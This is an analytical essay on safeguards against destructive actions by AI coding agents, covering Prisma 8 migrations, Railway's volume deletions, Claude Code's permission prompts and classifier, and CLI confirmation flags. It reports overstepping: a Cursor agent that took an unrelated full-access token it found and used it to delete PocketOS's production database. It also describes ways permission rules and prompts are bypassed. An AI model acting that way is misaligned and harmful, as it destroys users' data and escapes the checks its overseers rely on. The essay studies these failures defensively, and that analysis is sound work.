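Prisma intends developers to use migrations in production. Each Prisma 8 database contains a marker that records which version of the contract it currently matches, and each migration specifies the version it starts from and the version it produces. If the marker differs from the starting version, Prisma refuses to run the migration and changes nothing. Each operation in a migration also has its own checks. For example, a migration that adds a `phone` column first verifies that the column is missing and afterwards verifies that it exists. Prisma labels operations that destroy data as destructive, so a review system can pick them out.

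Madden writes that a wrong `.env` or a wrong connection string ends in a refusal. That holds only if the wrong database is at a different version. Take a migration that leads from version A to version B, which the agent means to run on the development database:

| Database that the settings point to | Marker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| development | A | the migration runs |
| production, one release behind | an earlier version | Prisma refuses |
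| production, up to date with development | A | the migration runs |

The case in the last row isn't unusual, because development and production often have the same structure just after a release. The marker records the version of the structure, so it can't distinguish the two databases when they match. Terraform's saved plans cover this case with the lineage check.

The marker also guards migrations, but `db update` runs whether or not anyone has set up the database for it. The documentation says that `db update` must not be used on a production database because it leaves no migration behind, but the command doesn't check what kind of database it has reached. If the address is wrong, protection depends on whoever reads the list of losses.

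### Raw SQL and users' objections

Every safeguard so far applies only to callers that go through Prisma. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with the database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. Prisma 8 includes an optional check that rejects a `DELETE` without a `WHERE`, much as MySQL's safe updates do, but it works inside the application, so it doesn't check what an agent runs through `psql`.

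Removing the reset could push some agents toward raw SQL. Developers have good reasons to want an empty test database, and an agent that finds no reset command may write `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE`, which deletes a PostgreSQL database's default schema and all its tables without asking for confirmation. A better way to get an empty database is to create a new one and leave the old one alone. Prisma's `npx create-db` command sets one up in seconds, and Prisma deletes it after 24 hours unless somebody claims it.

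That database runs on Prisma's own paid hosting platform. The strongest protection Madden announced in July, a service that makes a backup and then runs migrations remotely, would run there too. The agent would hold only a token for requesting a migration, not a connection string. Users on Reddit had suspected that the company's interests now lay in selling its hosted products. They also complained that Prisma 8 felt like a different product and that its migrations made the SQL harder to see.

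Madden (2026), in *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?*, answers that the library stays open source, that the core contains no code for Prisma's hosted products, and that every migration folder contains the literal SQL for developers to review. Madden also admits that the company's priorities "will be biased toward our financial incentives". The reply is fair about the library, but it doesn't resolve the critics' objection about the remote service, because a team that hosts its database elsewhere has to build the equivalent itself.

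Prisma, which has a new tool to sell, also benefits from the claim that agents delete databases because tools are badly designed. The shadow-database losses support the claim, since two people's agents and one person working by hand lost data in the same way. So far, the only evidence that Prisma 8 prevents such losses is its design, because Madden gives no measurements of how often agents lose data with either version.

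Many users can't adopt the new design yet. Prisma's documentation still calls version 8 a release candidate, although npm installs it by default. Version 8 supports PostgreSQL, with MongoDB support in early access and SQLite support still experimental. Projects on MySQL or SQL Server stay on version 7, which has the reset command and consent variable.

Database permissions can limit an agent regardless of which tool version it runs. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner, the owner of its schema or an administrator can drop the table, and deleting rows requires a separate permission. If an agent connects through a read-only account, `DROP TABLE`, a forced reset and a misdirected `migrate diff` all fail with an error. Migrations then need a second account, which a reviewed pipeline can use. Antipov also recommends read-only access by default and separate test databases. Wisp's agent had owner-level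 access only because nobody had deleted a settings file after an earlier debugging session.

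## Railway: deletion that could be undone on the website but not through the API

Prisma built its safeguards into a command-line tool, so they protect only callers who use that tool. The problem is wider for hosting companies, because customers can usually reach the same service through a website, a command-line tool and an API, and the company may protect each one differently. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent used the API of the hosting company Railway to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The API had no confirmation prompt or force flag.

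### Three ways to delete the same volume

A database on Railway keeps its files on a volume, which is a rented disk. Customers can delete a volume on Railway's website, with the command `railway volume delete`, or through Railway's API (application programming interface), the part of the service that handles requests from other programs. Each API request is sent with a token, a long string that works like a password.

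Companies usually build confirmation into the website and the command-line tool and leave it out of the API. The source code of Railway's tool, docs.rs' *railwayapp 5.6.1*, shows where the question sits. `railway volume delete` works like this:

1. If the caller passed `--yes`, the tool skips the question.
2. If not, and the output goes to a terminal, it asks whether the user is sure, with "no" as the default.
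3. If there is no terminal either, it stops with an error that recommends `--yes`.
4. If the account uses two-factor authentication, it requires a one-time code.
5. It sends a request called `volumeDelete` to the API.

A program that sends `volumeDelete` itself starts at step 5.

| Route | Question before deletion | Undo before the incident | Undo since |
|---|---|---|---|
| website | yes | 48 hours | 48 hours |
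| command-line tool | yes, unless the caller passes `--yes` | none | 48 hours |
| API | none | none | 48 hours |

Many services, including Railway, leave confirmation prompts out of their APIs because the callers are programs that can't answer them. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critical article on the PocketOS case, defends the practice, arguing that a caller with valid credentials can be assumed to mean what it asks for. Akamai, another hosting company, warns customers in *Delete a volume* that the deletion cannot be undone. But Railway already let users undo deletions on its website and had not extended this to the API.

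### The deletion

The two main accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab. They agree on the sequence of events. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume.

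The agent had no token for that, so it searched the files on the computer and found one that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, which Crane blames on Railway's permission system and Abdelwahab on a token-creation process that didn't make it obvious which level of access to pick. The agent then used `curl`, a general tool for sending web requests, to send this instruction:

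`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

In the query language that Railway's API uses, a mutation is a request that changes something. The deleted volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

A filter that looks for `rm -rf` or `--force` would have let this command through. A person would also have had trouble judging it, because the command identifies its target by an ID, and nothing in the text shows whether that ID belongs to staging or production. Crane doesn't mention a permission prompt. The Daily WTF assumes that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's protections.

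When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from the rules it was given, which is not evidence of why it acted. That objection is sound, and the reason for the deletion remains unknown. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, so it does not cover an API call to a hosting company. Instructions that list dangerous commands can miss others, just as filters that search for them can.

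### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the API call also deleted the backups' records, which made the backups "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer.

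Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, which supported Crane's reading. In August 2026 Railway still told customers that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume, and recommended also exporting the database's contents. Crane had no way to know the condition of the disaster backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway had not told him whether it could recover anything.

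Abdelwahab and Crane also describe the API differently. Abdelwahab says the agent used a "legacy endpoint" that let it skip protections Railway had already built. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying at first that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the API call as the ordinary way to delete a volume and said it would permanently delete the data. Railway's command-line tool used the same call.

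Railway's staff knew about the gap, too. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that, while repairing a database that wouldn't start, they had used `volumeDelete` on the wrong one of two volumes and deleted production data. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Nobody in the thread mentions the disaster backups, and a bot later closed it as solved. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so apparently a person who ran the command deliberately had already lost data because the API had no undo.

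### The weekend without records

The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so all reservations and customer accounts created since then were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were gone from PocketOS's database.

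Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. That figure matches the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post, not how long the software was down or the data was missing. By then the firms were working again from the old backup, but three months of data were still missing.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and the data apparently came back in full. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, Cooper helped restore it within an hour of stepping in. If so, most of the delay came before he got involved. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by 30 April. A customer with the same problem but without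 that publicity might have waited longer, or received the answer that antjanlaban got.

### How the 48-hour hold works

Railway changed the API within days and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). A `volumeDelete` request now starts a soft delete, as deleting a volume on the website already did. Abdelwahab had earlier explained the mechanism in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. Railway's server records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the workspace's administrators. If someone cancels before then, the server clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data on the disk and then cleans up its own records.

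The simplified code in that post suggests why the API lacked the hold. The server delayed a deletion only if the request asked for a delay and included both a user and the ID of a staged change, which is an edit that the website lists for review before applying it. If any of these was missing, the server deleted the volume at once. A direct API request would normally have no staged change. Abdelwahab doesn't draw the connection, but it would mean that missing information led the server to delete the volume irreversibly.

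Under the new rule, the same request from the PocketOS agent would still have taken the database offline, but Crane would have had until Sunday afternoon to cancel the deletion. He contacted Railway within ten minutes of it, well before that deadline. The change also covers homemade scripts and the command-line tool, because it was made on the server that handles all of these requests.

Four days after the announcement, a user accidentally deleted a production volume, and Railway pointed them to the restoration link in their email. The thread, *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), is marked as solved.

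### What the hold costs

Keeping deleted data for two days costs little. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user called meirelon puts the price of a 116 MB volume at about $0.02 a month. At that rate, holding a terabyte for 48 hours costs around $10. But the amount stored grows when a caller creates and deletes many databases. An automated test that does this with a 1 GB database a hundred times a day would always have about 200 GB waiting for deletion.

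Limits on space can matter more than the price. In May, an anonymous user reported in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that they could not reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's allowance. The reply was that customers could not force the deletion.

Railway's staff can't shorten the window either. In August, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) asked the company to remove a leftover volume of about 199 MB, and Railway's support bot answered, "This window cannot be shortened". The wait is a nuisance for leftovers, but it is more serious for a customer who has stored medical records by mistake and must erase them immediately. That customer would have to delete the contents first, through the database or the file system, and let the empty volume expire.

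The rigidity also protects the data. A "delete now" option in the API would work as a force flag, and an agent that found its first deletion incomplete could add it. An exception for urgent erasure would need an approval that the agent can't supply, such as a code from a person's phone.

Railway's messages can also mislead callers about the hold. Meirelon's command reported that the volume was deleted, but the volume still appeared in the list, so meirelon ran the deletion five times. Alfer-svg tried six ways to delete a volume, including attaching it to a temporary service and deleting that service, in a project that also contained a live production database. An agent that checks its own work could easily do the same, and each attempt is another chance to delete the wrong volume. Meirelon suggested that the message mention the 48-hour retention, which would be an easy improvement.

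Restoring a deleted volume can also fail. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another anonymous user (2026) reports accidentally deleting a development database in July and trying to reattach its volume. The command reported success, but the volume was frozen and unreadable. Only the link in the email to administrators would have restored it, and the team lost the data.

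### What an undo cannot reach

The hold delays the deletion of a volume but not changes to the data inside it. An agent with the database's password can still drop every table, as in the Prisma cases, because Railway's server never receives a request that it could delay. `rm` replacements that move files to the trash have the same kind of limit.

Soft delete is harder to build inside a database. The usual method marks a row as deleted instead of removing it, so every later query has to leave out the marked rows. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison reports the developer Brandur's argument that this complexity and risk outweigh the benefit, and that copying deleted records into a separate table that expires is better. The objection is weaker for Railway's version, because nothing reads a frozen volume.

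No hold can recall a secret once someone has copied it. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway's systems and copied customers' variables, the settings where they keep passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*. There was nothing to restore, because copying deletes nothing. The remedy for a leaked key is to cancel it and issue a new one, but that does not reverse whatever the attacker has already done with it. An agent that posts a password publicly creates the same problem.

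A service also can't take back emails or payments once they are sent. Railway could restore PocketOS's database, but Stripe had already continued billing customers whose accounts were missing, and the rental counters had already gone through Saturday without it.

### Undo compared with confirmation

Abdelwahab describes Railway's rule as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The May announcement gives the reason: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." This contrast is too simple, given antjanlaban's deletion and the people who deleted home directories by hand. But the rule doesn't depend on it, because an undo works the same way whether or not the caller hesitated.

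Crane asked instead for confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples are typing the volume's name, a text message and an email. An agent can type a name, so only the text message and email meet his condition, and the email does so only if the agent can't read the inbox. A person can also approve a deletion by mistake, as Grigorev did when he agreed to `terraform destroy` because he was wrong about what it would delete. If Cursor had asked Crane whether it could delete a staging volume, he might well have agreed.

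| What happens | A person confirms first | A 48-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong volume, and the user notices the same day | helps if the question makes the target clear | the data comes back |
| The agent and the user both believe it is a test database | the user agrees to the deletion | the data comes back |
| The agent deletes on Friday evening, and nobody looks until Monday | may prevent it | too late |
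| The agent sends out a password or an email | may prevent it | no help |

The third case shows that a 48-hour recovery window is short for a company that closes at weekends, although the email might reach someone. Some of Lenovo's storage systems keep a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default, according to Lenovo's *Protection against accidental volume deletion*. iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, which saved Davidov's family photos.

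For deletions, an undo protects better than confirmation against a caller that doesn't hesitate, because someone can see the result before deciding whether to keep it. Confirmation is more useful for actions that nobody can undo, and there it has to come from a person. Railway now treats one such action, deleting single files from a volume, more strictly than deleting the whole volume. An agent may run `railway volume delete` with `--yes`, and the hold applies. But according to Railway, `railway volume files delete` won't run when an AI agent calls it. This block works only if the tool recognizes the agent, and an agent that can log in to the server could delete the same files with `rm`.

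## Permission prompts in Claude Code: how often people stop a dangerous command

Railway's hold and Prisma's checks each cover a single service or tool. An agent program can ask for permission before running any command, whether it is `rm`, a Terraform command or a script the model wrote. The prompt gives a person back the chance to reconsider before the command runs. Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to these prompts in Claude Code, including results from an experiment with more than a thousand testers.

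### The prompt, the rules and the off switch

In March 2026 Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. An example in Anthropic's documentation shows the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, above four possible answers:

- approve the command this once
- approve it and stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`
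- approve it and turn on auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands instead of the user
- refuse

When a user tells Claude Code to stop asking, it saves an allow rule, a pattern such as `npm test *` for commands it will run without a prompt. The star stands for any text, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same repository. Users can also write deny rules, which block a command, and ask rules, which always bring up a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

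The rules compare text, so they have the same weakness as the filters for `rm`. A deny rule for `git push` doesn't stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. An allow rule can be far wider than it looks. Someone who allows `python *` to avoid repeated prompts also allows any Python script that deletes files.

The flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns off Claude Code's permission prompts for a whole session, so it acts as an assume-yes flag for every command the model will write. The command-line tools' own confirmation prompts stay on. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone uses the flag in an interactive session and asks them to accept responsibility. It saves the answer and doesn't ask again. Non-interactive runs never show the warning.

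Even with the flag on, Claude Code still shows a few prompts, including one before an `rm` command that targets the root directory, the home directory or the current project folder, among others. The December 2025 command that ended in `~/` should now trigger this prompt. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. The check recognizes only some forms of deletion, so a Python script can still remove the same folders. Users can turn off this prompt by starting Claude Code with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

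### What 97% approval means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how often people stop a dangerous command. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 3% of commands, probably mostly because they find them unhelpful rather than dangerous.

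People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python or Node, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

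In the same survey, 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also click through more prompts, but the difference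 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to block a command.

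The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
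| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed. The 110 commands in the bottom row, about one in ten, would have run even with both checks.

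People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those early in a session to about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Tiredness or habit may explain the fall, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

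Even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so the effects of a long session can explain only a small part of this failure.

### How far the result applies to real work

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty is whether testers behave like developers with something to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects and no mistake could destroy a database they relied on. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a deletion on the vendor's machine may have correctly judged that little was at stake.

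Two other features of the study could push the figure in the opposite direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of the commands that have destroyed data looked routine or named their target only by an ID. Having their own data at stake doesn't always make people cautious, as Grigorev's agreement to `terraform destroy` shows.

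Anthropic paid for the study, sells the product, and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. It says auto mode makes its models for long-running work more practical, which gives it a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In the post, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% would depend heavily on which ones they were.

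Independent experiments found people doing considerably better, under easier conditions:

| Study | Who decided | Unsafe requests among those shown | Unsafe requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | half | 45.0% |
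| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 20 volunteers | half | 75.8% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 12 of the 34 people who had to decide on every action approved it.

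In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. Some of the unsafe requests broke a restriction the user had stated earlier. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file containing the raw invoice rows. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests.

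The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the share of unsafe requests is a likely one. People who find every second request suspicious keep looking for the next. In Anthropic's study, a suspicious request appeared once among dozens of harmless prompts, and such requests are probably even rarer in daily work. The volunteers with the ordinary prompt also took a median of 16 seconds per decision, and few developers would spend that long on each of a hundred prompts.

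Asking people fewer questions didn't help in Yan's experiment. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. People stopped 53.9% of those seven, no more than the group that had to answer 18 questions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for deletions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unsafe actions that came up. Their rules stopped fewer unsafe actions than asking about everything did.

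### The classifier that replaced the prompt

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's own subscription plans have started in auto mode, and the current version does the same on every plan. Claude Code runs file reads and edits inside the project without review, because the user can reverse edits through Git, provided that Git has recorded the earlier version. The classifier reviews most other actions in two steps:

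1. A quick check answers only "block" or "allow", and leans toward blocking.
2. If the quick check flags a command, the model goes through the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and can clear the command.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to get a command approved. Claude Code also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, which would otherwise let commands skip the review.

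The standard list of blocked actions covers many of the commands that have destroyed data, including force-pushes, hard resets, `terraform destroy` and wildcard deletions in `/tmp`. The classifier also blocks `rm -rf` on a variable if it can't determine the variable's value. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and passes the result to the classifier. A person asked to approve `git reset --hard` in a permission prompt doesn't normally get that information.

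When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Non-interactive runs have no user to ask, so in March Claude Code ended them at either limit. It now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work.

Anthropic gave the classifier's error rates in its March post. The two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. The quick check alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, so adding the second step greatly reduces interruptions but lets more unauthorized actions through.

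With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. The classifier has also changed since March and now runs on a newer model by default.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took that as consent to a force-push. People make the same error when they approve an action because they agree with its purpose. Claude Code's current rules require the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push will overwrite.

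Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone "manually approving every action carefully". The August experiment suggests that few people work that way for long. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Based on Anthropic's figures, that review will probably catch less than the classifier does unless it is slower and better informed than answering a permission prompt.

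### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in actual use. It used sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, all from May and June 2026 and all flagged for review by its safety systems. A model rated each session's harm from 0 to 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a production database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

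These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind. Suppose its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, which may run longer and so contain more to flag. The rate of serious harm would then be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. It is equally possible that auto mode sessions were flagged less often than manual ones, which would make the advantage larger.

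Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't, in their experience or in the risks of their work. In sessions with manual approval, allow rules may have let the harmful command through without a prompt. The comparison supports the claim that auto mode does no worse than the way people actually use the prompts, but it provides little evidence of how auto mode compares with people who read them.

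### Did hesitation ever protect much?

Designers have long doubted the value of confirmation prompts. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that people who always answer "yes" soon make the answer part of the command, so the prompt no longer protects them. He preferred an undo function. Hossain and colleagues summarize later research on security warnings. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so some warnings may work.

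All of this predates coding agents, but it fits the decline from 17% to 5%. It also helps explain the low starting point, since testers who already used such tools would have brought the habit with them. Another likely reason is that many prompts leave out information a person needs to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

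None of these studies measured the older situation, where people type a destructive command themselves and the tool asks whether they are sure. Those people have chosen the target and know the purpose, so the prompt only has to catch slips, whereas an agent's user is reviewing a command the agent wrote, for reasons the user may not have followed. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a measure of how often `rm -i` or Terraform's `yes` prompt has saved anyone's data, and nobody seems to have measured that.

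The deletions that people made by hand with `rm`, Railway and Prisma suggest that confirmation prompts never gave strong protection. But people working by hand run far fewer destructive commands, and more slowly. Command-line design probably relied more on that low volume, and on what people learn by typing each step, than on the prompts. An agent removes both of these safeguards, and a permission prompt does not restore them.

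### Plans and single commands

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

Part of that gap has nothing to do with safety. "No" to a plan means "keep planning" and is the normal way to ask for a different design. Users also choose to see a plan, and they see one per task rather than one every few seconds. Still, the rate shows that people will read and object when the text is about something they can judge. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with diffs, which list the lines an agent has changed. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve destructive commands.

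*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and diffs give people the most information, while most prompts in commercial agent programs show a raw command on a single line. Hossain and colleagues measured how much the information matters by giving four groups increasingly complete prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
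|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, which only reorganized those facts, lowered unsafe approvals by another eight points, but with 20 people in each group that difference could be chance. The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer and felt more demanding, so showing them for every `npm test` would be impractical. They would make sense for the few commands that delete something.

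Approving a plan also gives the user less control than it appears to. In Claude Code, the first option a user sees after a plan is to approve it and continue in auto mode. If the user started the session with the bypass flag, that option turns off all further prompts. After approval, nothing limits the agent to the steps in the plan, whereas Terraform, when given a saved plan file, makes only the changes in that file.

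A plan in ordinary language also leaves out losses that only the tool can identify. In the 87-table case, the user had asked for one new field, and a plan to update the schema would have looked correct. The warning sign was the list of tables, which the database tool could produce but a description of the task would not contain.

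## Confirmation flags that the agent can set for itself

A database tool can list the tables it is about to drop, but the list protects them only if a person reads it before the tool drops them. Most of the advice published in 2026 on writing command-line tools for agents is instead about how to keep a confirmation prompt from stopping the agent. The usual solution is a caller-set confirmation, a flag or argument that is supposed to show a person's agreement but that the agent can supply itself. Prisma's consent variable works this way.

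### What the advice recommends

Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, announced in April that it was rebuilding its command-line tool because agents are increasingly the main customers of its APIs. In May, Chow (2026), in *10 Principles for Agent-Native CLIs*, combined Cloudflare's choices with lessons from other tools. Several similar lists have appeared, and they mostly agree:

- A command never waits for an answer. Chow's example is `mycli post delete post_8f2a`, which hangs because nobody is there to confirm.
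- Output is available as JSON, a text format that labels each value, so that another program can pick out one field.
- An error lists the valid choices, which lets a model correct its command in one attempt.
- A dry run shows the effect of a change in advance.
- Repeating a command does no extra harm, because agents often retry.
- A `--yes` or `--force` flag skips the confirmation prompt.

Most of this helps people and scripts as well. The last item is the troublesome one. rararulab's *Agent-Friendly CLI Design*, one group's rules for its own tools, puts the two kinds of caller side by side:

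```
my-cli delete --service api         # a person gets a confirmation prompt
my-cli delete --service api --yes   # an agent gets none
```

Cursor's *cli-for-agents* is a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when it designs or reviews a command-line tool. Its text, as it appears in Tessl's *cli for agents*, recommends the same flags and keeps the safe default for people. Agents that follow it will build the bypass into new tools. According to *your cli tool has a new primary user*, a program called cli-agent-lint checks commands such as `delete` and `destroy` for a `--yes` or `--force` flag, so a tool that required a person to confirm them would presumably do badly.

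The flag that makes the tool usable by an agent also removes the protection of the confirmation prompt. A person who types the command and knows its purpose still gets the prompt, while the agent skips it. Poehnelt, in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, describes agents as "fast, confident, and wrong in new ways", which is a good reason to give them more checks than people get.

The advice is right that a command left hanging at a confirmation prompt protects nobody, since users then turn to wrappers like the one for Antigravity. But it is wrong to treat a flag the agent can set for itself as equivalent to a person's answer.

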